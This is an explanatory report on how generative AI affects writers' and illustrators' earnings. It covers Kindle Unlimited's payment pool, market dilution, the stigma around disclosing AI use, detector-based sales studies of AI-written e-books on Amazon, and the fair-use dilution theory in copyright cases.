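# What generative AI does to the incomes of writers and illustrators as the stigma of using it fades

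## How writers and illustrators are paid, and what stigma about AI changes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from a written instruction. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, writers and illustrators have used generative AI to make in minutes what once took them days or months. Many don't disclose this because readers, publishers and fellow authors often disapprove, and creators who are found to use it can lose sales, contracts or reputation.

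A novelist might draft with AI, tell nobody, and expect attitudes to soften within a few years. Others expect the same. In PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*, the romance novelist known as Coral Hart likens today's hostility to AI to the earlier hostility to e-books and to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription. If attitudes do soften, the novelist will no longer have to fear exposure, but every other author will also be free to use AI, and readers have limited money and time. Whether the novelist ends up better off depends on how authors earn, what AI does in the novelist's particular market, and which parts of the disapproval fade.

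### Five ways of earning

Writers and illustrators often combine several kinds of income. The most familiar is the sales royalty, a share of the price of each copy sold. Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, pays authors 70% or 35% of an e-book's list price and up to 60% on print sales, according to Amazon's *Earn more with us*. The 70% rate applies only in certain territories and within a price band, and Amazon deducts delivery costs. Amazon raised the band's US ceiling from $9.99 to $12.99 in July 2026, according to Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). At the 70% rate, a novel sold as a $4.99 e-book earns its author about $3.49 a copy before delivery costs.

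In a subscription pool, readers pay a monthly fee for access to a whole library, and the platform divides a sum of money among the authors whose books they read.

A commission is a fee for a particular piece of work, such as a book cover or a set of product descriptions. The client usually pays an agreed price, however much the work later earns. With a licence, the creator keeps the copyright and sells permission to use the work. A magazine might pay once to print a drawing, while a stock image library might let thousands of customers download the same drawing for a small fee each. A paid following is a group of fans who send a creator money every month, through services such as Patreon, in return for early chapters or sketches, or just to support further work.

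Copyright law complicates the licensing of AI-generated work, whatever customers think of AI. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) explain in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that typing a prompt does not qualify. An illustrator who only types a prompt may therefore have no exclusive right to sell.

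### How Kindle Unlimited divides its pool

Kindle Unlimited costs American subscribers $11.99 a month. Amazon renamed it Kindle+ in October 2026, though most research on it uses the older name. Each month Amazon sets the size of a pool called the KDP Select Global Fund and divides it according to the number of pages that subscribers read for the first time:

author's payment = fund × (author's pages read ÷ all pages read)

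BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy* reproduces the 2015 notice in which Amazon introduced this method. The first two lines here use the round numbers from that notice, and the third adds some newcomers:

- The fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages, so each page earns 10 cents.
- One hundred subscribers finish an author's 100-page book, which makes 10,000 pages and $1,000.
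- Newcomers' books add 25 million pages to the total while the fund stays put, so each page earns 8 cents and the same author receives $800.

Actual rates are far lower. Breed, in *KU or wide, and how I'd decide*, puts the rate at about half a US cent a page. At that rate, an author earns roughly $1.50 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel, less than half of what the $4.99 sale would bring.

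A new book reduces other authors' payments from this pool only if subscribers read it, and it can do so in two ways. Subscribers may read more in total, which spreads the fund over more pages, as in the example. Or they may read the same amount but replace some of one author's pages with a newcomer's. If the author's count drops from 10,000 pages to 8,000 while the total stays at 100 million, the payment is again $800, even though the rate per page hasn't changed.

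This makes the page rate, which authors watch closely, a poor guide to how any one of them is doing. According to Written Word Media, a book-marketing company that has tracked the fund since Kindle Unlimited began, the fund grew about fivefold between July 2015 and June 2025, from $11.5 million to $58.1 million a month, while the US rate fell from 0.58 to 0.43 cents a page. Pages read must therefore have grown faster than the fund. Applying the US rate to the whole fund gives nearly sevenfold growth, though this is a rough calculation because rates differ by country. Neither series shows how the extra pages were divided between old and new authors.

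The pool is not fixed, either. Amazon reviews the fund every month with the aim of making enrolment attractive to authors, according to its *Royalties in Kindle+*. When it added audiobooks to the US subscription in October 2026, including some with synthetic narration, it put in extra money for the listening to avoid reducing e-book payments, according to *Kindle Unlimited Becomes Kindle+, but Canadians Aren't Getting It All* (Quintet, 2026). The fund for that month came to $67.7 million. In the three-line example, increasing the fund from $10 million to $12.5 million would restore the author's $1,000. But Amazon's *KDP Select* describes the extra money as meant for audio, which does not commit Amazon to increasing the fund to match a growing supply of e-books. Amazon can also limit the supply, and since September 2026 it has let each author create no more than two new titles per format a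 week.

### Finite markets, dilution and crowd-out

A finite market is one in which the number of works offered grows faster than buyers' total spending or attention, even if spending is rising.

Dilution can follow, meaning a fall in the average work's revenue or visibility because substitutable works arrive faster than demand grows. A thousand new crime novels might therefore harm a crime novelist, but the same number of colouring books would do little harm. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about AI training, Judge Chhabria singled out market dilution as a theory that could decide whether the fair-use defence succeeds, but noted that the case before him lacked the evidence for it.

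A fall in average earnings doesn't necessarily mean that existing authors earn less. For example, 100 novels might earn $100,000 in total, or $1,000 each, before another 100 arrive and earn $10,000 between them. If that $10,000 comes from readers who would otherwise have bought nothing, the average falls to $550 but the existing authors lose nothing. If it comes out of the old novels' sales, the average falls to $500 and the original authors earn $900 each. The averages are similar in both cases, so only the earnings of comparable human-written books can show whether anyone lost income.

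Crowd-out is a fall in the number of works that human creators produce or sell, caused by competition from AI works. Dilution can happen without it. The 100 novelists might all keep writing at $900 a book, because they enjoy it or have no better-paid work, in which case their incomes would fall but their output would not. Economists usually look for crowd-out among incumbents, the creators who were active before the AI tools arrived, because in a count of everyone publishing, newcomers would offset the incumbents who left.

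### Tool, rival product and substitute

AI can enter these markets in three quite different ways, and the money ends up with different people.

An established author may use generative AI as a tool. For example, a novelist might still plan the story and revise the draft, but finish four books a year instead of one. The novelist's yearly income can then rise even if each book earns less.

Newcomers may use generative AI to make rival products. People who would never have completed a novel can now put one on sale, and Reimers and Waldfogel mention a service that promises a finished book in under half an hour. Any income from such books goes to the newcomers, while incumbents who work without AI face more competition and don't benefit from the savings it offers.

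Clients may also use the software themselves. A shop owner who used to hire a copywriter might ask a chatbot to write the product page instead. The copywriter then hears from fewer clients, but this loss doesn't show up in counts of new releases because product pages aren't listed in any catalogue. Concealment also matters little, because the client is the one using the AI. Disapproval of AI restrains the shop owner only if the shop's customers would mind.

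### Stigma, and who learns about the AI

Stigma here means social disapproval that reduces a creator's sales, contracts or standing when their use of AI is known. Suspicion alone can have the same effect. The publisher of the horror novel *Shy Girl* withdrew it over AI concerns, although there is still no agreement about how its author wrote it (University of Liverpool, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, 2026). Authors also put pressure on publishers. Reimers and Waldfogel note that by April 2026, an open letter asking publishers never to release books "created by machines" had 448 signatures from authors and others in the trade.

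Disclosure means telling someone that AI was used, and everything turns on who that someone is.

Authors can disclose their use of AI to a platform without readers learning of it. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even after heavy editing, but not work that AI only assisted. It does not pass this information on to shoppers.

When a writer or illustrator discloses AI use to a client, the publisher or art director buying the work can refuse it or renegotiate the fee, but the client's own customers may still never hear of it. Disclosure to the public, through a label on the product page or a note in the book, reaches the people who buy and review the book. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants rules that would make such labels compulsory. Speaking openly about using AI is also different from labelling a particular book. Hart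 gives interviews about AI but sells under more than ten pen names that hide her identity, as Wilkins (2026) points out in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*.

The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings, sales or price that a work suffers because people learn it was made with AI. Concealed use is AI use that the creator does not tell the buyer about. It avoids the penalty until people find out.

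### What could change when the stigma ends

The end of stigma could involve at least three separate changes, some of which would raise the secret novelist's income and some of which would lower it.

As the stigma fades, buyers may stop valuing work less because they know it was made with AI. This would directly benefit authors who already label their books as made with AI. Novelists who hide their use of AI would not gain sales, because their readers did not know about it and so never valued the books less. These novelists might even lose an advantage as openly AI-written books become more attractive.

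Authors who have avoided AI may start using it as the stigma fades. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors by the book-promotion service BookBub, cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45% used AI in their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to. If some of that 48% started using AI, they would add to the supply of books, and because the market is finite, they would take some sales from authors who adopted AI early. It is hard to guess how many would switch. More than three quarters of the non-users called AI use unethical, and those who sincerely believe this may keep abstaining even after readers stop caring.

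Writers and illustrators who use AI may also stop hiding it. Openness doesn't by itself increase the number of books, but it removes the burden of secrecy, including the fear that a contract will collapse, so the novelist who had been using AI secretly does gain. Readers can also tell which books were made with AI, so those who still prefer human work can find it more easily and perhaps pay extra for it.

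These three changes need not happen together. Authors could disclose their AI use before readers become more tolerant of it, and lose income as a result. Readers could stop caring while most abstainers still avoid AI, which would benefit those who already use it. A novelist who secretly uses AI would lose out if many abstainers started using it and readers' spending barely changed, since the novelist would no longer risk exposure but would certainly face more competition.

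### Difference-in-differences

Economists can't observe what writers and illustrators would have earned without AI, so they often use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group.

Suppose illustrators whose style AI imitates well each sold 20 pictures a month before an image generator came out and 15 afterwards. Illustrators whose style AI imitates badly also sold 20 each before, but 18 afterwards. The second group's drop of two presumably has another cause, such as a weak economy. Subtracting it from the first group's drop of five gives the estimated effect of AI, which is three fewer pictures sold a month by each illustrator in the first group.

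The subtraction is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the generator. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in step in the months before it appeared, but that check cannot rule out spillovers. If displaced illustrators move into the safer style, the added competition lowers sales per illustrator in the comparison group too, and the estimate of AI's effect comes out too small. If buyers who dislike AI pictures move to the safer style, its sales rise and the estimate comes out too large. Concealed use is a further problem for studies that sort people by whether they use AI, because some of those counted as non-users may be using it.

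Comparing the periods before and after AI tools were released has a further limit for the secret novelist's question. Where disapproval arrived along with the tools, the comparison measures the effect of AI with the stigma in place. Estimating the effect of losing the stigma requires evidence from markets that differ in how they treat AI work, or from experiments that change what buyers know.

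## Self-published genre fiction on Amazon, where readers are not told about AI

Around September 2023, Amazon began requiring self-publishing authors to tell it about AI-generated content (Cader, 2023, *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*). The rule, set out in Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, was still in force in late November 2026. It covers new books, edited books that authors republish, and cover art.

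Readers rarely find out that a book was made with AI. Amazon doesn't tell them, and Krass notes in *AI-Assisted Writing* that authors typically don't either, citing a reviewer who thought it shameful of Amazon to sell such books without informing customers. Some shoppers will guess from the prose, the cover or an implausible number of titles, so AI books still face some of the disclosure penalty. But because most buyers see no label, they already behave somewhat as they would if the stigma had gone. Many writers, however, still avoid AI on principle or for fear of exposure.

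### The books, the sales data and the three bands

In July 2026 Chakrabarty and colleagues published a study of how AI had affected sales in this market. It covered genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, whose readers come back for familiar kinds of story. They considered self-published e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding those whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, since these had practically no sales. They then drew a random sample of 15,000 books, stratified by genre and release date, of which 14,419 had usable sales records. About 60% of the sample is some form of romance.

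One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales, prices and ranks up to June 29, 2026. The researchers bought each book or got it from its author or a library, then ran the full text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They sorted the books into three groups by the share of text Pangram flagged. None of the books included a statement on whether it contained AI text.

| Band | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
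|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text (nothing flagged) | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25% flagged) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text (more than 25% flagged) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The sales and revenue figures cover each book's launch window, from its first pre-orders to 90 days after release. The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none, based on dividing each group's share of revenue by its share of titles. The pattern is similar with cutoffs other than 25%. With a 50% cutoff, for example, the top band has 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

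These shares cover the whole period, and AI books did much better towards the end. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 but about 20% of the sample's sales in the second quarter of 2026, when books with light AI text had about another 19%. The sample excludes books published before 2023, so the AI share of all genre fiction sold on Amazon must be lower unless older books sell very little.

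AI books also reached the top ranks. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 sampled books with the best sales ranks. Books with light or substantial AI text held almost none of these places in early 2023 and roughly 40% by the second quarter of 2026. Among books entering a quarterly top 25 for the first time, the share with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31%. These lists omit older books and anything outside the sample, so they differ from Amazon's own bestseller lists. AI books were still under-represented among the biggest sellers, making up only 10% of the top 5% by launch sales.

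The researchers also measured what share of the top-25 books with no AI text kept their place from one quarter to the next. The share fell to about 28% and then recovered unevenly to about 62%. The early fall is hard to interpret because the sample seems to contain fewer than 50 books per genre from the first quarter of 2023, so at first a book could make the top 25 by beating about half its rivals. Places would have become harder to keep as the sample grew, whether or not the new books contained AI text.

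### What the growth figures can show

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the market was diluted because supply grew faster than demand. By the first quarter of 2026, the catalogue of everything released so far was 38.3 times as large as three years earlier, and 19.2 times as many books sold at least one copy during the quarter. Quarterly sales grew only 7.3-fold and quarterly revenue 8.9-fold.

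Much of this gap could have appeared without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the catalogue starts almost empty. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have reached 13 times its first-quarter size after 13 quarters. It grew 38.3-fold, so authors released about 2.9 times as many books in the average quarter as in the first.

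Comparing the number of selling books with revenue has a similar problem. Every book in the sample was new in the first quarter of 2023, whereas by 2026 most were months or years old, and books usually sell best soon after release. If authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one, average revenue per selling book starts at $1,000. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books share $340,000, or about $262 each. That is a drop of 74%, even though a new book still earns $1,000 in its first quarter. The growth figures reported for Amazon imply a drop of about 54%, but they aren't enough to work out how much of it comes from the ageing of the catalogue.

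The same figures suggest that roughly 44% of the additional books have no AI text, 26% have light AI text and 30% have substantial AI text. This estimate assumes that nearly all the books from the first quarter were human-written. If the catalogue grew 38.3-fold to reach 14,419 books, it began with about 375 in the first quarter. At that pace, 13 quarters would have produced about 4,900 books, some 9,500 fewer than the sample contains. About 9,070 of the sampled books have no AI text, some 4,200 more than that pace would have produced.

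Chakrabarty and colleagues say that books containing AI text were largely responsible for the growth, but by this estimate that is true only if books with light AI text are included. Human authors apparently also faced much more competition from one another, which could have lowered their earnings even if nobody had used AI. The estimate is reliable only if the sample reflects the real number of releases in each quarter and the detector missed few AI books.

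### The first 90 days on sale

Chakrabarty and colleagues have better evidence in their comparison of launch windows, which counts only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. A novel from March 2023 and one from March 2025 are therefore measured over the same length of time. Old books can't pull the average down, and it no longer matters that the catalogue started out empty.

Still, among books that sold at least one copy, the 2025 releases earned less on average than the 2023 releases in six of the eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, the 2025 releases earned less in seven of the eight. The second result matters more for human authors because poorly selling AI books can't have lowered those averages.

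There are still reasons for caution. Revenue per book rose in all three bands in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before falling below its 2023 level. Averages in publishing also depend heavily on a few hits, so one fewer bestseller in 2025 can lower a genre's average even if the typical author earned no less.

The comparison also tracks books rather than people, and the authors who wrote without AI in 2025 were not the same group as in 2023. If some of the better-selling authors had taken up AI by then, their books left the no-AI band and lowered its average, even though these authors may have been earning more than before. If mostly weak sellers took up AI, the average would have risen and hidden some losses. Newcomers who write without AI could also lower the average, since they have no following yet. Reimers and Waldfogel, who track established authors, conclude that AI has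 not displaced those who were active before large language models, though authors can keep publishing while earning less per book.

### The fantasy exception

Unlike in the other genres, revenue per book rose in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, by 21% for all books and by 35% for books with no AI text. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, AI use also started latest and was least common in these genres.

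Fantasy, the exception, serves as a rough comparison group. Returns to human-written books fell where AI was common and rose where it was rare, which is what dilution would produce. If readers had lost interest in self-published e-books, or had less money to spend on them, returns should have fallen in fantasy too.

But fantasy may be an exception because it became more fashionable over these two years for reasons unrelated to AI. Readers tired of AI-written romance may also have moved to fantasy, and that part of its gain would make AI's effect look too large. There is no good way to check whether the genres were moving in step before ChatGPT's release, because the data begin after it, in January 2023.

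In science fiction, AI books gained top-25 places faster than in most genres, yet revenue per book rose 4% across the genre between 2023 and 2025, while it fell for books with no AI text. Since few of the 2023 books contained AI text, this suggests that by 2025 science fiction books with AI text were earning more on average than those without it. The sample includes only about 450 science fiction books, so a few hits could explain the difference.

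Chakrabarty and colleagues also grouped each genre's monthly catalogue by the share of books with substantial AI text. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places where AI books were least common and about 63% where they were most common. Part of this difference would appear even if readers chose at random, because the number of places is fixed and human-written books make up a smaller share of the catalogue where AI books are common. Writers who lose places also don't necessarily lose income, because total spending in a genre can grow.

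The researchers present all of these comparisons as associations, because genres differ in too many ways for one to be a reliable stand-in for another. Still, the launch-window result and the fantasy exception together make it fairly likely that AI books took some revenue from human-written ones, though how much is unknown.

### Kindle Unlimited and the pull of a free trial

Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so AI books might do better there. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked genres by the share of titles that had ever been in the programme and compared the top and bottom groups, leaving out the middle. Books with no AI text outsold those with substantial AI text in both groups, but their lead was narrower in the genres that relied more on Kindle Unlimited, by 8.5 percentage points for sales and 8.4 points for revenue. The researchers adjusted for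 the month and for how common AI books were.

This fits the idea that AI books compete most strongly where readers don't pay per book. The evidence is weak, though, because it compares only a few genres, and those popular with subscribers may also be the ones AI imitates best. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not interpret it as a causal effect of the programme.

The data also don't show what authors received from the subscription pool, so the study can't establish whether AI books reduced human authors' payments from it. The sales panel does not separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, and the study calculates revenue as copies multiplied by price. If those copies include borrowed books, the study overstates revenue whenever a borrowed book pays its author less than a sale would.

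### Authors who took up AI

The idea of AI as a tool suggests that it should make authors more productive. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified the month when each author name first released a book with substantial AI text, then compared its monthly output before that month with its monthly output over the following year. Of the 385 names that went on to release more such books, 287 increased their output.

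That figure makes the effect look more common than it was, because it leaves out authors who released one such book and no more. Of the 824 names the researchers could follow, 311 (38%) increased their output. Some of the 824 had no earlier book in the data, so any later release counted as an increase. An established novelist can't infer from these numbers how AI would affect their own pace.

The additional output was spread fairly widely. The most productive quarter of the 385 author names accounted for about 60% of the later AI books, and a few names had dozens of new books a year. Authors often use several pen names, so the true concentration is probably higher.

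A few AI books made a lot of money. The best-selling one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, or about $8 a copy. If Amazon paid its 70% royalty on every copy, the author would have received around $450,000 before delivery costs. The top-earning author name took in $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut, from eight books. An author like this seems closer to a novelist who uses AI as a tool and still puts effort into each book than to a mass producer. Krass recounts that Bill Johns, at the other extreme, has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy.

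These authors were picked because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. But they show that an author in this market can use AI without telling readers and earn a very good living. Competing authors may lose visibility as well as sales. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg (2026), in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, that a little-known author's book might not even appear among Amazon's related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. That is plausible, but the study has data only on sales ranks, not on Amazon's recommendations or search results.

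### How the detector works, and what it could miss

All of this depends on telling AI text from human text. Chakrabarty and colleagues removed items such as dedications and copyright pages, split each book into chapters, and ran the chapters through the AI detector Pangram 3.3, which divides each chapter into shorter passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages with any label other than "Human Written".

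The score therefore measures how widespread AI text is in a book, not how much work the AI did in any one passage. It also doesn't match Amazon's rule. Authors who draft their own chapters and have AI polish them don't have to tell Amazon, but Pangram might flag some of their passages. A book with no flagged passages may still have an AI-generated plot or cover.

In reported tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts, or one in 2,500, and missed 0.14% of AI texts, or about one in 700. At that miss rate, it would have missed about four of the study's AI books, too few to matter. Version 3.3's wider validation sample had 566,745 texts from 15 domains. Novels on sale may be harder to classify, because their writers have a reason to disguise AI text and may rewrite it or run it through software that makes it read as more human. Version 3.3 catches such text better than earlier versions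 did. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite three independent audits of Pangram, but at least two date from 2025, before this version existed.

An undetected AI book is counted in the band with no AI text, and its effect on that band's average earnings depends on how well it sells. Suppose human-written novels earn $1,000 each in both 2023 and 2025. If 10% of the books in the 2025 no-AI band are undetected AI novels earning $400 each, the band's average drops to $940. This would look like a 6% loss for human authors, though none had lost anything. If the undetected books were instead the most skilfully written and popular AI novels, earning $2,000 each, the average would rise to $1,100 and could hide a real loss. Either way, the study would underestimate how common AI books are.

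False alarms mostly affect the light band, because a single flagged passage is enough to remove a book from the no-AI band. If a human-written novel had 200 passages, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, the novel would have about an 8% chance of landing in the light band. Some books there may therefore be entirely human-written, which might help explain why the band's share of sales is almost as large as its share of titles. The detector is much less likely to wrongly flag more than a quarter of a novel, unless the author's style repeatedly misleads it.

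Outsiders can't easily check the results. The computer code is public, but the agreement with the publisher forbids releasing the sales data.

### Market dilution in court

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and one of the four factors courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, authors sued Meta for training AI models on their books. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, although he supported the theory of dilution. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that by dilution he meant that a model trained on copyrighted books can help people produce countless competing works very quickly, even if none copies the originals.

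Judge Alsup, also in California, had just rejected this idea in a case against Anthropic, reasoning that authors could no more complain about such competition than about "training schoolchildren to write well". Chhabria disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, holding that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying.

The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence. According to Mass Law Blog, they had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and relied mainly on press reports of AI novels flooding Amazon, while Meta produced data showing that the launch of its model had not affected their sales. Chhabria expected plaintiffs with better market evidence to win often, according to the law firm Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025).

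Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their study as evidence of this kind. It addresses Chhabria's question of whether AI books reduce the sales of the books they compete with. But a court must consider harm to the works that the defendant copied, and the study covers only books released since 2023. Many of these may have come out too late to be in the training data of the models used to write the competing books. The researchers note that copyright law does not protect authors from AI competition if nobody copied their work.

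They looked for a link to older books by measuring how much of each text consists of rare phrases, found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Among the 50 highest-earning books in each group, the figure was 45.0% for those with substantial AI text and 37.7% for those with none. Award-winning novels averaged 19.1%. The overlap does not prove that an AI book copied from any particular title, and human-written bestsellers also reuse many such phrases.

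No later court appears to have decided a case on the basis of dilution. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), which criticises the dilution theory, calls this ruling the first federal appellate decision on AI training. But ROSS had built a legal search engine that generated no new text and competed directly with the company whose material it had used, so the case did not concern a flood of new works.

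The next test may come in New York, where Judge Stein is considering whether OpenAI's training on books and news articles was fair use. He accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and at least 44 of them discuss dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to AI-generated books. The Authors Alliance, Kang's organisation, argued that dilution is ordinary competition, which copyright law does not forbid. If courts accept the dilution theory, some authors might recover money from AI companies, regardless of how readers come to view AI.

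Novelists who hide their use of AI need to know why AI books sell, though a court deciding on dilution would not. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help, since readers who knew about the AI might be less inclined to buy. They acknowledge that they can't tell, because none of the AI books in their sample disclosed it and they had no openly AI-written novels for comparison. They also suggest that a pen name that releases books quickly may build a loyal following among readers who dislike waiting, but they can't test that either. If these books sell because of secrecy, compulsory labels would greatly reduce their sales. If they sell because of speed, labels would have less effect, and any author willing to use AI could copy the method.

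## All new e-books on Amazon: reader benefits and established authors' output

The sales data on genre fiction begin after ChatGPT's release and track individual books but not their authors. Reimers and Waldfogel cover a wider market over a longer period, studying new English-language e-books of every kind released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They have no revenue figures, but they can compare books released before and after AI tools arrived and track what established authors went on to publish.

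Reimers and Waldfogel's conclusions have changed as their evidence improved. In January 2026, they had no direct measure of which books contained AI text, and they estimated that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from books by a quarter to a half. In May, they added AI detection and put the gain at about 7% for books released in 2025. In the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest. They also replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title, which suits the evidence better because they mainly measure how many people read a book rather than how good it is.

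### Where the growth came from

The economists used Amazon's search page to count new releases each month in 30 categories, and found just over ten million in total. They sampled about 331,000 of these titles, roughly 160 for each category and month, and weighted the sample to match the full count. For 48,193 of the sampled books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, an AI detector. They classed a book as AI if Pangram flagged any of the preview, so a novel with a human-written opening and later chapters written by AI would count as human.

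Monthly releases held steady at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The yearly figures in the May revision give a rough count of the books without AI text:

| Year | New e-books | Average AI share | Books with no detected AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23.1% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 33.6% | 1.22 million |
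| 2025 | 3.08 million | 52.7% | 1.45 million |

By these figures, books with AI text account for about nine-tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025. The AI share rose within each year and passed 60% during 2025.

Novelists publish in less affected categories. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, travel releases grew ninefold and self-help releases fivefold, while romance releases grew threefold and literature and fiction releases by only about 30%. Both fiction categories were among the five with the lowest AI shares. Romance's growth despite its low AI share is consistent with the sales data on genre fiction, where many of the additional books had no AI text.

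The influx was hard to see outside Amazon at first. The number of new ISBNs, the identifiers that publishers register for books, fell between 2023 and 2024. Self-published titles with ISBNs then rose by 38.7% in 2025, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

### Why the average fell while the 500th-best book improved

Reimers and Waldfogel measure usage by the number of customer ratings a book has received. Ratings are a fair but imperfect stand-in for sales. In older data, the correlation between the two was almost 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. Recent books have had less time to collect ratings, so they projected every book's count to six years after release, using how quickly books of each age gained ratings between February and April 2026.

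Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month, and their average rating was 0.2 stars lower. They also had worse sales ranks, which suggests the gap in the number of ratings isn't only due to readers of AI books being less inclined to leave them. The gap in usage narrowed between 2023 and 2025, but the number of AI books grew so quickly that the average new book's readership still fell.

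Yet the 500th most used new book in a category now tends to have more readers than the book in that position did before. Suppose 1,000 new books come out each month, and the 500th gets 20 ratings. Then another 2,000 AI books start coming out each month, and 200 of them get more than 20 ratings, but none gets as many as the book in 200th place. About 700 books now have more than 20 ratings, so the 500th must have more than 20. But the share of books with more than 20 ratings has dropped from about half to under a quarter, and the top 200 books are the same as before.

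In this example, readers who look beyond the biggest hits have more to choose from. But the author whose book used to rank 500th has gained nothing, and the book now ranks about 700th.

Where a category's releases grew by an extra 10%, average usage fell by about 6%, but usage at any given rank below 600th rose by about 12%. The top 200 books in each category and month showed no clear improvement. In the paper's January version, only the top 100 showed no improvement.

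Andrey Fradkin, an economist who works for Amazon, was unconvinced by the January version. He argues in *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, that ratings may reflect demand rather than quality. If more people take up romance, for example, romance novels at every rank will collect more ratings and authors will write more of them, with or without AI. Platforms also keep changing how they ask for ratings, which alters the number of ratings per sale. Fradkin wanted to see an AI detector run on the books that had supposedly got better.

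The May revision partly addresses his point. AI books released in 2023 were concentrated at the low end of usage, but by 2025 some had moved well up the range. The number of human-written books at each level of usage hardly changed, so AI books probably improved the middle ranks, though demand may also have grown in some categories.

### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how much of it comes from AI books with a nested logit model, a standard way of working out from people's choices how much they value the options. The calculation has four steps:

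1. They treat each book's projected ratings as sales and divide them by ten times the US population, which gives the book's market share. The share left over stands for people choosing none of the year's new books.
2. They infer each book's appeal from its share. Choosing no book has an appeal of zero, and a book that more people choose must appeal to them more at its price.
3. They set a number between 0 and 1 for how interchangeable books are. Near 1, a new book takes nearly all its readers from other new books. Near 0, it mostly attracts people who would otherwise have read none of them. The economists use 0.443, from their own 2021 research on reviews and ratings.
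4. They calculate the value of the whole year's selection, remove the AI books, leave the appeal of the others unchanged and calculate it again. The difference is the gain from AI books.

| Year of release | Gain at 0.443 | Gain if books are less interchangeable (0.25) | Gain if books are more interchangeable (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.44% | 0.59% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 3.26% | 4.38% | 1.45% |
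| 2025 | 7.23% | 9.82% | 3.19% |

The percentages are relative to the value of that year's human-written releases. They leave out older books, so the gain as a share of everything people read is smaller.

In this model the gain depends almost entirely on the share of readers' usage that goes to AI books. If that share is *a* and the number from the third step is *σ*, the formula reduces approximately to:

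gain ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1 − σ) − 1

AI books made up more than half of the titles released in 2025 but only about 12% of the usage, a share calculated backwards from the 7.23% figure. The same calculation gives less than 1% for 2023 releases.

The model also implies a loss for human authors, which the economists do not report. With the substitution parameter at 0.443, a little under half of the AI books' readers would otherwise have read a human-written new release, so human-written books lose roughly 5% of their readers. The loss is about 3% if books are less interchangeable and about 9% if they are more so. These figures depend on an assumption about substitution, and the loss has not been measured directly. In the model, the more closely AI books resemble what is already on sale, the less readers gain from them and the more other authors lose.

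The estimated gain is probably too high in one respect, because removing every AI book amounts to assuming that its author would otherwise have published nothing. An established novelist who drafts with AI would probably have written something without it.

An earlier calculation avoided this problem by comparing all books released before and after AI tools arrived, whether or not AI wrote them. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), consumer surplus would have fallen by 13% if the number of releases had stayed the same while average quality fell. Releases actually grew from 3.6 million in 2020–2022 to 6.7 million in 2023–2025, and consumer surplus rose by about 5%, so all of the benefit came from having more books to choose from.

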